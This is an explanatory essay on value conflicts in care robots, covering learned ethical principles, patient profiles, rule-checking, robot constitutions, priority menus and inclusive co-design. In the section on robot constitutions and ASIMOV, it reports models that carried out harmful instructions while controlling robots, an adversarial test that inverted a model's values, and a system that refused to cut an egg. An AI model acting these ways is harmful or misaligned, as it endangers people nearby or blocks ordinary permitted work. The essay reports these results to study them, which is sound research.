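Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had a computer learn priorities from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. They started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several basic duties, such as doing good and avoiding harm, each of which holds unless a more pressing one overrides it. Ross gave no formula for deciding which duty is more pressing.

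In the Andersons' method, each case offers a choice of actions, such as reminding a patient again or accepting her refusal. Each action gets a score for how far it satisfies or violates each duty, and an ethicist says which action is better. A program then searches for a general principle that matches the ethicist's judgments in all the cases. The robot scores its possible actions and uses the principle to choose between them.

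In Scientific American, the Andersons describe a robot that uses such a principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take a medicine. The robot is a Nao, the small humanoid that Bartneck's team used in pictures. According to UConn Today, the University of Connecticut's news site, the robot also uses the principle to decide when to tell an overseer, such as a doctor, that the patient hasn't taken the medicine.

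In a simplified example with invented numbers, a doctor tells the robot that missing a heart drug could do harm rated 2, building up steadily over four hours. Calling a nurse against the patient's wishes is a violation of her autonomy rated 1. If the robot has learned to call once the expected harm is as large as the violation, it will call after two hours. It will never call about a missed vitamin with a maximum harm of 0.5. If a more cautious doctor rated the harm from missing the heart drug at 4, the robot would call after one hour.

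Like the medicine robot that Formosa and Ryan imagined, this one can respect one refusal and report another. It also treats the same refusal consistently, which a tired nurse might not. However, the ethicists and the doctor make the decisions, and the patient appears only as a score for autonomy. Two ethicists could reasonably disagree about a case like Helen's refused water tablet, but the program needs one answer to learn from. Critics also object that the method relies on ethicists' intuitions and so repeats any mistakes in them.

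A later version for the Nao had seven duties: to honour commitments, stay ready for work, prevent harm, do good, respect autonomy, avoid leaving the patient without interaction and prevent her from staying immobile. None of these covers fairness between patients. The Andersons do imagine a robot, in a scenario they call theoretical, that must decide which of two care-home residents gets the television remote and gives it to the one who missed her programme the day before. The robot they built shows that a machine can apply a learned principle, but not that patients would find its reminders reasonable.

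### A profile for each patient

Adam Poulsen and Oliver Burmeister, two Australian researchers, would give the patient much more influence. They propose that a care robot keep a profile of what each patient values and use it to make trade-offs while providing care. The three groups on the ward would not have to agree on a ranking, because the robot could treat each patient according to her own.

Suppose the robot hears two patients, Ana and Bert, get out of bed in their separate rooms. For each patient, it can ask through the door whether they need help or call a nurse at once. In this invented example, asking scores 1 for safety and 0 for privacy, while calling a nurse scores 2 for safety and −2 for privacy. Ana's profile has a weight of 1 for safety and 3 for privacy, and Bert's has a weight of 3 for safety and 1 for privacy.

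| Patient | Score for asking | Score for calling a nurse | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1 × 1) + (3 × 0) = 1 | (1 × 2) + (3 × −2) = −4 | Asks |
| Bert | (3 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 3 | (3 × 2) + (1 × −2) = 4 | Calls a nurse |

Busse, Kernebeck and colleagues (2021), in *Views on Using Social Robots in Professional Caregiving*, give one reason to want profiles like these. They held a workshop with 88 people from Austria, Germany and Switzerland, including health professionals, patient advocates and software developers. They concluded that people's judgements of social robots depend on their experience and values, so care robots need to take account of individual perspectives. *Machine Ethics in Care* discusses a similar idea, a robot that acts as its user's "moral avatar" to increase the user's autonomy.

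There is much less evidence that profiles work. Poulsen and Burmeister first tested their approach on four experts. That may be enough to find obvious faults in a design, but it can't show whether patients can describe their values accurately or whether they like how the robot behaves afterwards.

A profile also gives the patient less control than it seems to. Ana probably said something like "I don't want people barging in", and someone turned that into a privacy weight of 3. Someone also decided that a nurse's visit lowers her privacy by two points. If it lowered it by only half a point, calling a nurse would score 0.5 for Ana, still less than asking. But if her privacy weight were also 1 instead of 3, the robot would call. She could not predict this from her profile, so the robot should show her what it would do in a few ordinary situations and let her correct it.

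Profiles are least useful when patients affect each other. If Ana and Bert shared a room, the robot could not both keep a nurse out for Ana and bring one in for Bert. A patient's profile can also conflict with medical care. Dignum and colleagues think a robot carer should base its decisions on the user's values while keeping her safe and healthy by following the doctor's care plan. That leaves open what the robot should do when she objects to the care plan itself.

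### Rules with exceptions

Another approach is to agree on rules for particular situations, with exceptions for when a different value should come first. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to do this with lawyers, ethicists, engineers, carers and the people who will use the robot. Its example is a robot that helps someone get dressed at home and can also open the curtains, call a support team and look for signs of distress.

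1. The team identifies the relevant principles, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
2. The team finds something practical to stand in for each principle, and links it to what the robot can do. The user's instructions can stand in for autonomy, for example, because the robot can recognise speech. This leads to a simple rule: when the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.
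3. The team looks for problems with the rule. In this case, passers-by might see the user undressed.
4. The team identifies the conflict, here between autonomy and privacy, and decides which matters more in that situation.
5. The team adds an exception, then returns to the third step to check whether the new rule causes new problems.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives a later version of the curtain rule with two exceptions. In plain English, it works like this:

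- When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them,
- **unless** the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why,
- **unless** the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

The robot follows the last exception that applies, so it would open the curtains for someone who was both undressed and highly distressed. Autonomy normally comes first, privacy comes first when the user is undressed, and high distress matters more than either. The patients, nurses and relatives on the ward could all accept this rule even if they never agreed on which value matters most in general.

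They might also notice that the rule, as written, lets the robot overrule the user for the sake of her own privacy unless she becomes very upset. She may not mind if the curtains are open, especially if she lives on the tenth floor. A better exception would have the robot point out that she is undressed and ask whether she still wants the curtains open. The distress exception also relies on the robot reading speech and facial expressions, which it may do badly for people with Parkinson's disease.

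#### Checking the rules for conflicts

Sensible rules can produce absurd results when several apply at once. Software can find some of these problems before anyone builds the robot. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates rules like Townsend's into formal logic so standard programs can reason about them. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example in which one rule requires the robot to notify a carer and another, meant to protect the user's autonomy and privacy, blocks the message.

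Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, work through a more dangerous example. Their prototype robot helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help in an emergency. Two of its rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
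- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Each rule seems reasonable by itself, but the two conflict if the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by the third minute, while the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. A checking tool detected this conflict. Another tool detected that the fall rule would leave an unconscious person without help, because that person can't agree to anything.

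Calinescu and colleagues repaired the fall rule by limiting the exception to responsive users and shortening the ban on calling to one minute. The robot then needs a way to tell whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer. The tools also check the robot's design against the rules. In one imagined design, the robot finished fetching ingredients before dealing with a fall, and the software produced a sequence of events in which help came too late.

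The repair removes the contradictions but doesn't settle the moral question of what the robot should do when a conscious user refuses help. The new rule forbids a call for the first minute, and after that it neither forbids nor requires one. The people writing the rules still have to choose whether the robot should then respect the refusal or override it, as Draper and Sorell's participants wanted in Louis's case.

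This approach gives power to whoever takes part in writing the rules. Townsend and colleagues say that consultation makes the result more legitimate, but they don't expect it to settle every dispute, and they accept that there are deep conflicts "we may simply have to live with". They present the method as a proof of concept. Calinescu and colleagues say that users and lawyers sometimes ask for things that engineers can't build, and that engineers sometimes misunderstand what users and lawyers mean. There is also no agreed way to tell when a set of rules has enough exceptions. If the disagreements or technical problems are too serious, they recommend cancelling the robot, and they count cancellation as a good outcome of the process.

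### Written principles for robots with language models

A robot that uses a language model can take rules written in ordinary English. Researchers at Google DeepMind call these rules a robot constitution. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), the model receives the constitution before each request, then evaluates whether an instruction would violate it. One constitution includes the rule "I should communicate clearly and obtain consent before performing any actions".

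People can write a constitution themselves, but DeepMind had AI models generate most of the ones it tested. A model was given a photograph of an ordinary home or office and suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator edited the photograph, and the model wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. Software then combined thousands of these rules.

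The model also amended rules by generating cases in which they would go wrong. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being, which might stop a surgical robot from making the first cut in a life-saving operation. The amended rule requires the robot to minimise harm instead. This is similar to adding an exception in Townsend's method, but software proposes both the problem and the solution.

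#### How well the constitutions worked

Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a collection of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Some questions came from photographs and others from hospital reports of real injuries. The score was the percentage of answers that matched people's judgements. The team also ran an "adversary" test, which told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution. This imitated a model that someone had tampered with. Results for Gemini 1.5 Pro included:

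| Instructions given to the model | Normal test | Adversary test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| A modern Hippocratic Oath | 85.6% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| A short "good person" constitution, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline result is the 84.3% average in the bottom row. But for a model that nobody has tampered with, the 128 rules raised the score by only about four percentage points, and the short constitution did slightly better. Even this may overstate the constitutions' benefit, because the model without one had to answer a vaguer question. The long constitution's main advantage was in the adversary test, because specific rules such as "do not leave the fenced area" still work when a model's idea of goodness is reversed,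 unlike "be a good person".

The best constitution is about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, so a nurse probably wouldn't read it. A 32-rule constitution of about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3% and seems a much better choice for a hospital that wants its staff to check the rules.

The benchmark's scoring also hides disagreement. The researchers had people vote on the preferred answer to each question, so a robot can score highly by always siding with the majority. That works for questions such as whether to put a finger under a knife, but less well for questions such as whether to report that someone has refused medicine. In a live demonstration, the system objected to cutting an egg because its constitution included a rule against harming living things. The researchers point out that some people would agree with that objection.

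Sermanet and colleagues recommend that people review the rules and adapt them to each place, rather than use one constitution everywhere. A factory might want its robots to freeze when a person approaches, but a hospital robot has to work near people. A hospital that reviewed and adapted the rules carefully would have real influence over them, whereas accepting the generated rules as written would leave the decisions to DeepMind's researchers, the people who labelled the examples and the model that wrote the text.

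#### Knowing a rule and following it

Later tests show that a model can recognise danger described in words and still handle it badly in practice. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of ASIMOV. Three leading models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the likeliest injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. But when models were given a physical limit, such as a maximum weight to lift, and asked to point to suitable objects in a picture, they broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Extra training in reasoning about such limits helped.

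In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's actions and talks to people. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports large gains over earlier models in following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. The model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and restarted it only when the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

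Asking for help would be valuable on a ward, but a good score on ASIMOV-Agentic would not establish what a hospital's robot may do there. *ARC* (2026) notes that the test covers a model's behaviour, but does not settle what a specific robot has permission to do at a specific site. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work such as healthcare.

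*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) supports this caution. It tested twelve AI models in simulated household scenes where an ordinary instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. When the researchers asked directly, ten of the models judged more than 87% of the dangerous instructions to be risky. When the same models controlled the robot, only two refused them in more than 70% of attempts. In about half of the harmful attempts, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. A hospital should therefore test a robot's actions as well as its answers about its rules.

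### A short menu and a way to object

The techniques described so far mostly try to find the right rule in advance. Carmen Ng, of the Technical University of Munich, assumes that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about whom a robot should help first, and that language models will keep behaving somewhat unpredictably. Ng (2026), in *Designing for Disagreement*, proposes a procedure for living with both problems:

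- **The institution approves a short menu of priority rules.** It might include helping people in order of arrival, putting urgent needs first or putting vulnerable people first. The institution excludes discriminatory rules from the menu.
- **Authorised staff select one rule for a period**, such as a shift. They can't keep switching, so the robot stays predictable.
- **The robot states the rule when it makes someone wait.**
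- **The person who has to wait can object to that particular decision** and ask for a member of staff.

The last step provides contestability, which means that an affected person can, in practice, challenge a decision and have it reviewed. An objection doesn't change the rule for everyone else. If the person tries to switch the robot to another rule, the robot refuses and explains that only staff can do that.

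Ng illustrates the idea with a guide robot at a busy station, where a tourist wants directions and a distressed person has lost a wallet. A hospital ward would raise similar problems. Suppose a robot there can help only one patient at a time. Omar calls it because his glasses have slid under the bed and he can barely see without them. Ten seconds later, Ruth, who has just had an operation, calls because she feels sick and wants a bowl.

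The robot goes to Omar if the ward uses order of arrival, and to Ruth if the ward puts urgent needs first. A rule that puts vulnerable patients first could favour either, depending on whether the hospital gives more weight to poor eyesight or recent surgery. The hospital would have to define that rule more precisely before approving it.

The nurse in charge has told the robot to put urgent needs first this shift. The robot tells Omar, "Urgent requests come first at the moment. I'll come to you next." It should not tell him why Ruth called. Omar objects that he needs the toilet now and can't see the floor. The robot briefly explains the rule and passes his objection to a nurse, who can fetch the glasses herself. Ruth still gets her bowl. The robot records the rule, the delay, the objection and what happened next, so the ward can later review whether the rule is working.

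This has a big advantage over a vote because the hospital only has to find a few rules that people can accept, not the best one. Omar may still think order of arrival is fairer, but he knows why he is waiting and can do something about it. A patient who sees only a robot rolling past his bed can't tell whether he is next, whether it heard him or whether it has broken down.

However, the menu gives a lot of power to the people who choose from it. If the ward in the voting example approved all three values and let nurses select one every evening, the nurses could put safety first every night, and patients would never get their first choice despite having a say in the menu. A hospital could prevent this by allowing some rules only at certain times, or by requiring staff to explain a choice that never changes.

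Stating a rule also doesn't guarantee that the robot applies it fairly. A person or a model must judge that Ruth's need is more urgent than Omar's. If a language model does this, its biases could make it underrate some patients' pain, even while the robot announces that urgent needs come first. The ward could use the log to detect this only if it compared how long different groups of patients waited.

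Objecting may be hardest for the patients who most need to. Someone with dementia may not understand the robot's explanation, and someone who can't speak needs a button to object. Others will decide that complaining is useless. Ng acknowledges that some groups may find the process harder to use, and that people may trust a stated rule too readily. A ward with one nurse on duty also can't respond to every objection, and promising patients human help that never arrives could be worse than not offering it.

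Ng has not tested the proposal with users, but suggests comparing three versions of a robot: one that follows a hidden rule, one that states its rule, and one that states its rule and accepts objections. Researchers could then study whether people understand why they are waiting, think the process is fair, and can complete an objection under pressure. Until someone runs such a study, a hospital that adopts the idea should treat it as an experiment.

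### How the techniques compare

The techniques differ in how easily patients and staff can see the rule, how much disagreement they allow and how well they prevent discriminatory settings.

| Technique | Transparency | Room for disagreement | Protection against discriminatory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from ethicists | Experts can inspect the principle, but patients mostly see its results | Little, because the program needs one answer to each case | Weak unless fairness between patients is one of the duties |
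| Patient profiles | Good if patients can see what the robot will do | Plenty between individuals, but no way to settle disputes between them | Weak unless fixed limits override the profile |
| Rules with exceptions | Good, because people can read the rules | People can argue while writing the rules, but have little say afterwards | Good where a rule forbids discrimination, though sensors may still fail some groups |
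| Robot constitutions | The text is readable if it is short, but the model's use of it is hard to predict | A hospital can edit the text, but patients may have no say | A constitution can forbid discrimination, but the model may not comply |
| Ng's menu | Good, because the robot states the rule when it matters | Plenty, because people can object and the ward can use different rules | Excludes discriminatory rules, but not biased judgements of need |

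No technique suits every decision. Rules with exceptions are best for emergencies, because a hospital can check them in advance and the response to a smoke alarm should not need debate. Profiles suit matters that affect one patient, such as how often the robot speaks to her. Ng's menu is for decisions about whom to help first, which rules and profiles do not handle well. A language model can make the robot easier to talk to, but the evidence from *Look Before You Jump In* suggests that a hospital should not rely on the model alone to enforce limits.

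Separate software could enforce the rules instead. Sermanet and colleagues suggest an independent "safety brain" that checks instructions before they reach the robot's body, though they built only the part that checks an instruction against the constitution. Calinescu and colleagues propose guardrails separate from the rest of the robot's program, so a hospital can change a rule without retraining the whole system. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) also concerns enforcing rules with exceptions while a robot is running. All of these depend on good information, since a guardrail can't make the robot respond to a fall it doesn't detect.

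Combining techniques can also create new conflicts. Bert's profile might require the robot to call a nurse whenever he gets up, while the ward's night rule allows only urgent needs to interrupt the nurses. A simple solution is to put emergency rules above the ward's rule, and the ward's rule above individual profiles wherever another patient would have to wait. Bert should then know in advance that the robot may not always call, and staff should be able to make an exception if he is likely to fall.

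## How can people who are usually left out take part?

A robot can follow Bert's wishes only if somebody has found out what they are. This is harder if he has dementia, cannot speak or does not share a language with the staff. People in these situations also rarely help to design robots, so the robots may come with settings that suit other people.

### Who is missing

Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, reviewed who took part in 827 studies from a leading conference on human-robot interaction, covering 2006 to 2022. Participants tended to come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The studies also had gaps in recruitment and reporting by race, age, disability and body type. If a paper doesn't mention disability, a hospital can't tell from it whether any wheelchair users tried the robot.

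*A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (2026) reviews studies that used virtual or augmented reality to test social robots. Their participants included 616 university students but only 53 children, 38 teenagers and 42 older adults, although children and older people are the main users of robots such as Robin.

Studies sometimes include only part of a group. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) found that 86% of the studies it examined on technology for autistic people included no adults. One study of how age affects learning with robots compared autistic children with non-autistic children and non-autistic adults, but left out autistic adults.

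Other people may also speak for a missing group. In *Is it always watching?* (2025), American adults discussed privacy and home robots, including how children and elderly people might use them. Most participants were highly educated and aged 35 to 54, and the researchers warn that older people's own views could differ significantly. The study recruited only people who owned smart-home devices, which may have excluded those who couldn't afford any.

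A project can recruit older people and still miss the robot's intended users. In *'But obviously not for me'* (2010), the sociologist Louis Neven described tests of a prototype health robot in a laboratory and in older people's homes. The designers pictured lonely users who needed care, but the older people who tested the robot saw themselves as healthy and independent, and said it was for frailer people. If they were right, the designers needed to find those frailer people. But the testers may have needed some help and disliked being treated as lonely and dependent, in which case the designers needed to change the robot. The designers could not use a satisfaction score to work out which problem they had.

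A much-cited figure suggests that healthcare AI in general has the same problem. For *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, Long, Novak and Walsh (2025) searched a medical database for work on AI, design and values published between 2022 and January 2024. They found 819 articles, narrowed them to 70, and selected nine for full review. In *Who Is in the Room?*, De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026) describe those nine as the only articles that met the criteria for "meaningful engagement" with value sensitive design.

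Most of the nine projects addressed values such as trust and autonomy, with little attention to equity, justice or the wellbeing of employees. They did not necessarily involve people well either. Three consulted only clinicians, only two covered prototyping, and none was about a robot. The other 810 search results included reviews and papers unrelated to healthcare, so they should not be counted as 810 projects that ignored patients.

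### From consultation to shared decisions

In a consultation, people give their opinions and someone else makes the decisions. The focus groups that discussed Marie, Frank, Nina and Louis were consultations. In participatory design, the people affected share in the decisions. It grew out of Scandinavian projects in the 1970s, in which trade unions helped shape the computer systems their members would use.

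A care home that asks residents to pick one of three robot voices is consulting them. It would be practising participatory design if the residents could also decide that the robot must stay silent at meals, or that the home should buy a minibus instead of a robot.

*Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually long co-design process. For 14 weeks, 22 people met for three hours a week to help design robots for an emergency department, a sleep clinic and a long-term rehabilitation facility.

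1. **Recruitment.** The organisers started with health workers from the three places, then added artists, programmers, hobbyist makers and residents of the rehabilitation facility.
2. **Finding problems.** Participants questioned a panel of health workers, then used 3D-printed miniature rooms to discuss how staff and patients move through a building.
3. **Storyboards.** Three teams, one for each place, drew scenes that contained 19 possible jobs for a robot.
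4. **Cardboard models.** The teams turned their favourite ideas into seven models and decided how people would communicate with each one.
5. **Full-size prototypes.** Each team built one robot body to sit on a wheeled base.
6. **A public showcase.** The teams presented their prototypes and talked about how they had made them.

Lessons on robotics ran alongside these steps, so that people without technical training could judge what was possible. Some found a demonstration of the control software too technical but enjoyed a session on the history of robots.

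Participants noticed problems while building the models that they had missed in the drawings. The sleep clinic team, for example, swapped two drawers so that a technician wouldn't have to stoop. Participants also raised conditions in care buildings that a laboratory demonstration had left out. The clinic's chief of sleep medicine asked what would happen on the wet floor of a shower area used by disabled patients. An artist pointed out that a robot turning round in a tight space might end up in somebody's room.

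However, the organisers had already decided the most important question, which was what the robots were for. They were to relieve staff of tasks that keep them from patients, so nobody could conclude that the patients' main problem was something else. The emergency team set aside its idea for a check-in assistant and concentrated on delivering supplies because a doctor had said that would be most useful. That may have been sensible, but nobody on the team was listed as a patient. Only two of the 22 participants were, and both lived in the rehabilitation facility, which has more than 500 residents.

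The participants were not paid, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted people who already liked robots. The organisers also knew many of the participants well, which may have discouraged criticism.

*Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence* (Bai, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports follow-up interviews with nine of the participants. Five said the process had made healthcare robots seem more promising, three hadn't changed their minds, and one had become slightly less optimistic after learning about costs and other limits. Four said that hospitals should not impose robots on every patient, and one of them suggested asking patients beforehand whether they were comfortable with robots. Only one of the nine was a patient, so these interviews can't show how most patients would feel.

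### When participants change the question

People who take part can also challenge what the researchers chose to ask. In the workshops on wellbeing robots that Axelsson and colleagues held, the science-festival visitors tried a robot, while the women in computing and the humanities scholars watched a video of one. All of them filled in a worksheet about six issues, including physical safety, data security and equality between users. Some objected that the worksheet ignored the wider setting, such as what would happen if an office used the robot. The researchers therefore looked beyond the six issues, and sorted people's concerns under four questions:

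- Is the robot safe, and how can we know that?
- Who is the robot built for and with?
- Who owns the robot and the data?
- Why a robot?

On the question of ownership, the scholars said they wouldn't use a wellbeing robot if their employer could see the data. They were more comfortable with a healthcare provider owning the robot. They feared that an employer might expect them to "perform a type of wellness", and that the robot could be used to silence complaints. A safety test would miss this concern, and a care worker could have the same fear about a robot that listens on the ward.

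These participants changed the analysis, but they had no robot to redesign. All three events took place at the University of Cambridge, and no patients took part. Axelsson and colleagues suggest a citizens' assembly, in which organisers choose members of the public by lottery to discuss a decision in depth. This could reach people who would never visit a science festival, but it would miss most care-home residents unless the organisers took the assembly to them.

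### Children and displaced families

Adults often take part on behalf of children. All 14 participants in Dogan and colleagues' focus groups on assessing children's wellbeing were adults. Seven of them, two parents and five professionals, discussed children with developmental language disorder, which makes it hard to understand or use spoken language. The other seven were professionals who knew about children from displaced families or worked in organisations that support them.

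The parents described things that robotics researchers could easily miss. One said her son pays close attention to body language because he learned to speak late, and often asks her why she is angry when she isn't. A robot with a blank face might worry him in the same way. She also thought he would open up more if the robot waited for him to start, because he was tired of people telling him what to do. Another parent liked the idea of a robot that needed the child's help.

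The professionals who discussed displaced families warned that parents might fear a child's answers could affect their immigration status. Some parents might also feel less valued by the health service if it sent a robot instead of a doctor. One professional thought the robot on show looked a little like a soldier, which could frighten a child who had lived through war.

After the parents' session, the researchers dropped a separate storytelling task and reduced several gesture games to simple imitation. But no children took part, nor did any parents from displaced families. The researchers recruited practitioners instead because forced migration is a sensitive subject. Protecting people from distress is reasonable, but some displaced parents might have preferred to decide for themselves whether to talk. The researchers could have offered them a private conversation with an interpreter and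 a support worker they trusted.

Children can often speak for themselves too. Dogan and colleagues note that researchers generally consider a child's own account a better guide to how the child feels than a parent's or teacher's. Children of eight and over can usually answer questionnaires well enough, although they find questions about emotions and abstract ideas harder. The professionals suggested several kinds of help:

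- send a short video beforehand so that the child knows what to expect;
- let the child answer with pictures, colours, emojis or building blocks;
- ask how a character in a picture feels before asking how the child feels;
- explain that there are no right or wrong answers, because children often try to please adults.

In most cases a parent has to give legal consent for a young child to take part. The child can still give or refuse assent, which is the agreement of someone who cannot legally consent. A girl who hides behind her chair when the robot comes in has refused, even if her mother has signed the consent form. The adults should also tell her who will hear what she says to the robot, because she has not agreed to share it if she believes the robot will keep it secret.

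Emergencies leave no time to consult patients or families first. De Masi and colleagues discuss AI that records children's resuscitations, and a robot with a camera would raise the same problem. They imagine a three-year-old who discovers at 18 that a company trained its AI on footage of the emergency. They propose contacting the family within 48 hours to explain each possible use of the recording, such as training staff or developing software. The family could then allow or refuse each use separately, and the strictest settings would apply until they answered. De Masi and colleagues also want parents and, where appropriate, young people to sit on the bodies that govern such systems.

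### People with dementia

One of the nine projects in Long and colleagues' review shows that people with dementia can help design technology that affects their freedom. The project designed a Danish phone app that tracks where people with dementia go and detects unusual movements. The 41 participants included people with dementia, relatives, volunteers, health workers and local officials. In workshops, they discussed conflicts between safety, privacy and social support, and the results guided the app's design. The project doesn't show that people with advanced dementia could take part in the same way.

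The format of a workshop can make it harder than necessary for people with dementia to take part. Someone who can't follow a two-hour discussion may manage 15 minutes in a familiar room with a person they know. They may find it easier to respond to a real robot than to a description of one. "Is that close enough?" is also easier to answer than "How should a robot respect your personal space?" Picture cards can help with more complicated subjects. With Talking Mats, a tool developed in Scotland, a person places cards under symbols to show whether they feel positive, negative or unsure about each topic.

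The robot also has to be usable. Bai and colleagues cite research on video-call robots in hospitals and care homes, where the robots' screens were too small and their voices too quiet for some residents. A resident who ignores such a robot may have failed to hear it rather than rejected it.

When a person may forget what she agreed to, researchers should explain the project again at each session rather than rely on a signature from the first day. They should also watch for signs that she wants to stop, such as pushing the robot away. In England, before including an adult who lacks the capacity to consent, researchers must normally ask a "consultee", often a relative, what the person would want. They must generally stop if the person seems to object, even if the consultee is in favour.

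### People who communicate differently

A person who cannot speak may be able to point at a letter board, choose pictures on a tablet or select words by moving her eyes. These methods are slower than speech, so a facilitator has to pause the discussion while she answers. Otherwise the group may change the subject before she has finished explaining, for example, why she objects to the robot's camera. Sending her the questions in advance would also help.

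Helpers must not write a person's message for them, even by accident. In facilitated communication, a discredited technique, a helper supports a person's hand or arm while the person types. When researchers showed the two people different pictures, the typed answers usually matched what the helper had seen. Most of the helpers believed the words came from the other person. A design team should therefore use methods that let the person answer independently, and check important answers by asking again in a different way.

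A patient who speaks another language needs a trained interpreter, even if a relative is available. A son interpreting for his mother may soften her complaint out of politeness or leave out something that embarrasses him, and she may avoid mentioning a problem in front of him. The organisers need to budget for interpreting and translated materials from the start, because they may be tempted to recruit only fluent speakers if the money runs out. Interpreting in the workshop won't help much if the finished robot works only in the majority language. The professionals who spoke to Dogan and colleagues wanted robots to support several languages and to communicate through more than speech.

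### When somebody else has to answer

Some people cannot express a view even with good support, so a proxy has to speak for them, usually a relative or carer who knows them well. But proxies are often wrong. David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in 2006 and found that proxies correctly predicted patients' choices about medical treatment 68% of the time. Those choices were mostly about hypothetical illnesses. There is little reason to expect better guesses about robots, which few families have discussed.

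Proxies also have their own interests. Suppose that Viktor, who has advanced dementia, likes to walk around his care home at night. His daughter wants a robot to lead him back to bed, because she lies awake worrying that he will fall. Her worry is a good reason to listen to her as a relative, but it is not evidence that Viktor would rather be in bed. If the design team records her answer as his preference, the project will have no record that he likes walking at night, and the robot will seem to be doing what he wants when it leads him back to bed.

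The team can reduce this risk by asking her both "What would your father say about this?" and "What do you want?" and recording the answers separately. It can also ask what he used to do before he became ill, and talk to the night staff, who may know that the walks calm him. It can watch how he reacts when the robot approaches. If he gets upset each time, that should count for more than anyone's prediction. The researchers who built the care robot Dori skipped this work when they assumed that older people and their families had the same goals.

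### Is participation just for show?

Inviting people to a workshop doesn't necessarily give them any influence. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look fair. They distinguish three kinds of participation. In the first, people do work that improves a system, often without pay or recognition. In the second, people are consulted briefly about particular decisions. In the third, people take part as a matter of justice, which requires a lasting relationship and a real share of power. An organisation can easily describe either of the first two as the third.

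Markelius, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Whether and How Social Robots Can Support Mediation*, warn that co-design can exploit disabled people's labour to develop technology that treats them as the problem to be fixed. Their own project looked at disabled students at Cambridge who need to ask the university for support. The researchers first asked the students what obstacles they faced, and then whether a robot could help at all, rather than presenting a robot and asking how to improve it. The students and advisers thought a robot could be of some use as a study companion or a source of information, but they doubted its empathy and worried about trust and unequal access.

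One reply to the criticism is that even modest participation can improve a robot. The technician at the sleep clinic benefits from the higher drawer although she had no control over the project's budget. This is a good reason to consult people, but it doesn't justify telling them they share power when they don't.

Another objection is that participants may not represent anyone else. If two residents could block a robot that the other 500 wanted, that would hardly be democratic. The problem gets worse when organisers choose the residents who are easiest to work with. This is a reason to give a small group only limited powers, such as the right to a written answer or to a wider vote. But the manufacturer represents the residents even less, so the objection doesn't justify giving it all the power.

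Many people don't want to spend their evenings designing robots, especially when they are ill, and they shouldn't have to. A patient could contribute for ten minutes from her bed, or choose a patients' organisation to speak for her. Sloane and colleagues object to treating participation as a quick fix for a system whose owners keep all the important decisions, but they don't argue against participation itself.

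### Three practical checks

A buyer who hears that a maker "designed this robot with patients" can ask three questions.

The engineers and researchers at a workshop usually earn a salary, so it is unfair to expect patients to give the same hours unpaid. It also excludes people who can't afford to work without pay. A participant who attended every session of Bai and colleagues' project gave 42 hours without pay. Dogan and colleagues gave the parents and professionals in their British groups a £15 voucher for 90 to 120 minutes, or £7.50 to £10 an hour. This is better than nothing but below the UK's minimum wage. Some people could lose welfare benefits if they accept a fee, so organisers should let them choose how to receive it. Organisers should also pay for transport, interpreters and replacement carers.

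**Could participants change or stop the project?** Participants can normally leave a workshop, but leaving doesn't stop the robot's development. The buyer should ask whether patients could have removed a feature, delayed a trial or ended the project, and whether they ever did. None of the three recent studies by Axelsson, Bai, Dogan and their colleagues describes such a power. That is understandable in early research, where there is no product to stop, but it would be much harder to excuse in a company about to put cameras in bedrooms.

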